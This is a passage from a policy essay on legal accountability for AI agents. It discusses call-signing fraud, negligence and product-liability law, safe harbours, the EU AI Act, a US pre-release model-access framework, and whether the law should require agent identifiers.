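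A signed call can also be dishonest. Industry figures quoted by the FCC suggest that 48% of illegal calls carry an A grade. When the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare companies, more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A grades to 3,978 calls that used faked numbers and an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice.

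The company that grades a call usually earns money from the caller, so it has a reason to grade generously. An agent's developer would have the same conflict of interest when vouching for its paying customers. Penalties for false grades have been weak. According to the FCC, the body that controls signing rights has permanently withdrawn them on its own initiative only from companies that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data.

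By law, telephone companies must also register before other companies may accept calls directly from them. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes the public list of registered companies, which has more than 11,000 entries. But bad actors still get onto the list, and some return after removal, so the FCC has proposed stricter entry rules and audits.

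Signatures still carry some information. In August, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls in TransNexus' data, but 1.6% of calls with an A grade and 7.8% of those with a C. Some of these robocalls will have been legal, such as appointment reminders. The figures don't show that the law failed, because nobody knows how many companies would have adopted STIR/SHAKEN voluntarily. But they suggest that a law requiring agents to carry identifiers would need someone to check that the identifiers are accurate and to expel those who lie.

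### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Courts can give a standard force without any new law. In an American negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard that competitors follow is evidence of what was reasonable. A company can also be liable for omitting a precaution that most of its industry omits. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

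A court might similarly decide that a developer should have kept logs. In California, defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But the victim still has to find the defendant, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses such as Ana's.

European law will put more pressure on companies to keep records. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company can rebut this. A developer with good logs will find it easier to defend itself. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would help someone whose files an agent had destroyed, but they would not help Ana.

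Two parties can also agree by contract on a security procedure for catching errors, under a model law on electronic transactions that 49 US states have adopted. If only one of them follows the procedure, that party can sometimes cancel a transaction in which it would have caught an error. If Ana and the shop had agreed that it would check her agent's spending limit, and the shop had skipped the check, she might have been able to cancel the order. However, it is unclear whether an agent's bad decision is the kind of error the law covers.

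A safe harbour gives legal protection to companies that follow a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses that follow an accepted security framework a defence against some data-breach lawsuits. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows guidance from NIST or a comparable body. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so it wouldn't affect a lawsuit by Ana.

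The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism. It presumes that a high-risk AI system meets a legal requirement if the system follows an officially recognised European standard covering that requirement. This could eventually give a standard for logs considerable force, but not over ordinary shopping agents, which aren't high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it. The code covers serious incidents involving the most advanced models but doesn't require agents to identify themselves to shops.

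Safe harbours reward adoption even if nobody else adopts, so they address free-riding as well as coordination. But developers may look for the most lenient standard that qualifies. A weak safe harbour would be worse for victims than none, because it would take away their claims in return for precautions that don't work.

Regulators can make an industry's standard binding by referring to it in their rules, as the FCC did with three documents on STIR/SHAKEN. California did something similar when it recognised the Global Privacy Control, and governments can write a standard into their purchasing contracts. Regulators can also hold companies to promises they made voluntarily. In 2014 TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to perform. A developer that falsely advertises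 its agents as conforming could face a similar case.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

The US government can pressure AI companies without a formal mandate. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release. Just Security points out that the order calls this framework voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security also argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

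On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July. The directive didn't rely on the voluntary framework, but other developers could see what might happen to a company that displeased the government.

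The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) also describes it as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, and says it is unclear which models it covers.

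The framework concerns models before release, so it wouldn't help anyone trace an agent. But it shows that a government can make a voluntary arrangement very hard to refuse if it has a separate power over the companies. Any future pressure behind the White House accord could work the same way. An accountability standard shouldn't copy the framework's secrecy, because if the rules are unpublished, shops and victims can't tell what a developer has agreed to do, and a small developer can't find out what would satisfy the government.

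### Should the law require identifiers now?

One argument for waiting to legislate is that the designs are immature, and a law that fixed one now could be even harder to change than an early industry standard. Another is privacy. A compulsory registry would hold information about far more people than a voluntary one, including many who had done nothing risky, and it would attract thieves, as South Korea's identity rule did.

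A mandate could also hurt small developers. Suppose identifiers, logs and a complaints service cost $200,000 a year. A developer with 20 million users would pay one cent per user, while one with 2,000 would pay $100 per user. The real cost would vary with size, and shared services could reduce it, but much of the legal and engineering work would be the same for both companies.

Arbel and colleagues propose a narrower mandate that answers part of this case. It would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, or to activities, such as driving, that are bound to affect strangers. Someone whose agent looks up recipes wouldn't have to register, and a hobbyist could experiment without hiring a lawyer.

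Narrowing the mandate wouldn't fix an immature design, but lawmakers could leave the format open. A law might require that a bank be able to identify, within a day, a person responsible for any agent that moves a large sum, and that the records be kept for a fixed period. Developers could then change their identifiers as the technology improved. Lawmakers would have to set some minimum tests, or companies would choose the weakest method that appeared to comply.

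A narrow rule would also miss some serious harms, since an agent can harass someone without spending anything. And if shops had to check agents only on purchases above $1,000, an agent could avoid every check by ordering Ana's three $900 laptops separately. American banks face the same problem with the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, and it is a crime to split up payments to avoid a report. Applying a similar ban to agents would require shops to recognise that the three orders came from the same agent, so even small purchases might need some form of identifier.
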